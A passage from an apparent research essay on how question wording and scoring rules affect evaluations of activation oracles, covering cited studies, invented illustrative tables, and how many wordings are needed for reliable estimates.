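Four answers can match a pattern by chance, so the test needs many repetitions. Torrielli and colleagues' design already includes them. Three questions form 3 pairs and 20 secret words form 190 pairs, so with 100 target prompts there are 3 × 190 × 100 = 57,000 tests for each oracle. These tests overlap heavily, so they are not independent, but they would show which pattern is most common. Torrielli and colleagues have released the oracles, the target models and the protocol, so anyone with enough computing power could run the analysis.

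If the oracle names neither word under either question, the test can't show why. The oracle may have read the word but failed to report it, like the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva examined. A probe inside the oracle can reveal this, but trying more wordings may never do so.

Written answers can also hide two different effects of wording. Let the score be the log-probability of "moon" minus that of "ship", so a positive score means the oracle gives "moon" the higher probability. The numbers below are invented.

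| | Moon model | Ship model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Rewording that shifts the default | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Rewording that weakens the reading | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under both rewordings, the oracle prefers "moon" for both models, and accuracy falls from two out of two to one out of two. The rewording that shifts the default doesn't change how much the activations move the score, so a different cutoff would restore the right answers. No cutoff could work reliably for the rewording that weakens the reading, because the activations then barely affect the score.

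Bauer and colleagues found a relatively stable AUC, which suggests that rewording a yes-or-no question mostly shifts the default answer. Rewording may affect open questions differently. We can't tell from Jo's data, because the experiment has neither scores nor unrelated activations for those questions.

### Errors in scoring

A scoring rule can make a model look sensitive to wording if it accepts an answer under one wording and rejects an equivalent answer under another. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in ordinary language models.

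They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when they scored the options by the probability the model gave each one. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether the written answer was right.

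Their data on individual questions support a weaker conclusion. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. That share was 48% on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. Stable averages hid these changes, as in the invented example with 100 items.

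Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, which implies that switching between two templates changed whether the answer counted as correct on at most 9% of questions, on average. This is a rough yardstick for oracles, because the models in that study received the question and all the relevant text in words.

The objection applies to the rewording test by Li and colleagues, which searches 20 tokens of output for the expected answer. This search rejects synonyms and late answers and accepts accidental matches. In a separate experiment with invented facts, they found that Patchscopes had received credit because the expected answer appeared by chance inside a longer word. Some of the trained reader's average loss of 0.044 could therefore come from scoring. To find out how much, one could allow longer outputs and have a judge compare them with the expected answers.

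Several oracle results would survive a more lenient judge:

- the trained reader's coin and shekel answers about New Zealand's currency
- the repeated "no answer" in the car-wash study
- the generic answers in the secret-word game
- the suppressed words in the study by Bersia and Gaintseva, who scored answers by a language model's judgment of their meaning and by the word's probability and rank, as well as by exact match

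The objection fits better where rewording a yes-or-no question changes the accuracy but not the ranking of the items.

Replacing free text with forced choice may not solve the problem, because forced choice scores fixed answers by their probability, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues blame for exaggerated sensitivity. It may also score the right word too low if the wording leads an oracle to start with a few introductory words. The pooled results don't show how large this effect is.

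Language-model judges also have limits. Hua and colleagues validated their judge on questions with known answers, but Bauer and colleagues found such judges noisy on open-ended descriptions from oracles, which often have no reference answer. For short answers, a careful scoring rule may be enough. On the MATH benchmark, a rule that recognized equivalent expressions ranked the models about as consistently across templates as the judge did (0.959 against 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement).

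### Wordings as a sample

An experimenter who tests three wordings usually wants to generalize to the many other ways a user might ask. The wordings are then a sample, just like the items, and testing many items can't make up for testing only a few wordings.

Torrielli and colleagues accounted for this when comparing confidence measures. When they redrew only the secret words at random, forced choice had a higher AUC than answer probability in all 1,000 sets on every oracle. When they redrew the words, target prompts and questions together, it still did in 98.1% of the sets on the Qwen3.6-27B oracle and 99.4% on the Gemma-3-27B oracle. The ranking was therefore slightly less certain than it appeared when only the secret words varied.

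On the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, the order reversed in 19 of the 1,000 sets. For each of the three wordings, about 37 sets should contain only copies of that wording, so if the order clearly reversed under any one of them, it should have reversed in at least about 37 sets. Probably none of the three wordings reverses it. But resampling only reuses the wordings in the experiment, so it can't show what a very different fourth wording would do.

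The uncertainty is much larger for accuracy itself. Suppose an oracle's accuracy is 0.30, 0.44 and 0.50 under three wordings, with 2,000 readings for each. The average is 0.41, and its 95% margin of error would be about ±0.01 if all 6,000 readings were independent. But as an estimate of average accuracy over all similar wordings, its margin is ±0.26.

The table shows how this margin shrinks with more wordings, assuming the spread between them stays the same. The last column gives the largest share of all wordings that could still fail, at 95% confidence, when every wording in the sample works.

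| Wordings tested | Margin for average accuracy | Share that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.26 | 63% |
| 5 | ±0.13 | 45% |
| 12 | ±0.07 | 22% |
| 30 | ±0.04 | 10% |

Three wordings are enough to show that wording matters if two of them get clearly different answers on the same activations, but they are far too few to show that it rarely matters. If the experimenter reports only the best wording, the result also doesn't show typical performance. Jo's closed question was the third attempt, and Karvonen and colleagues kept the better of two questions for each secret-keeping task. A wording chosen this way may work just as well on new items, but it isn't representative of what a user would write.

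These calculations also assume that the wordings are a random sample of what users would ask, but language models write most of them. Claude 4 Sonnet reworded the questions for Li and colleagues, GPT-4o did so for Hua and colleagues, and Errica and colleagues used the models they were testing. A sample from one model may leave out the abrupt or ambiguous questions that people write.

The number of wordings needed depends on how much results vary between them. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100, and Errica and colleagues settled on 30 because more made little difference. Both studies tested models that read ordinary text, and oracles may need more wordings. Testing more wordings doesn't have to increase the number of readings. With 12 questions and 25 target prompts instead of 3 questions and 100 prompts, the secret-word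 experiment would still have 20 × 25 × 12 = 6,000 readings.
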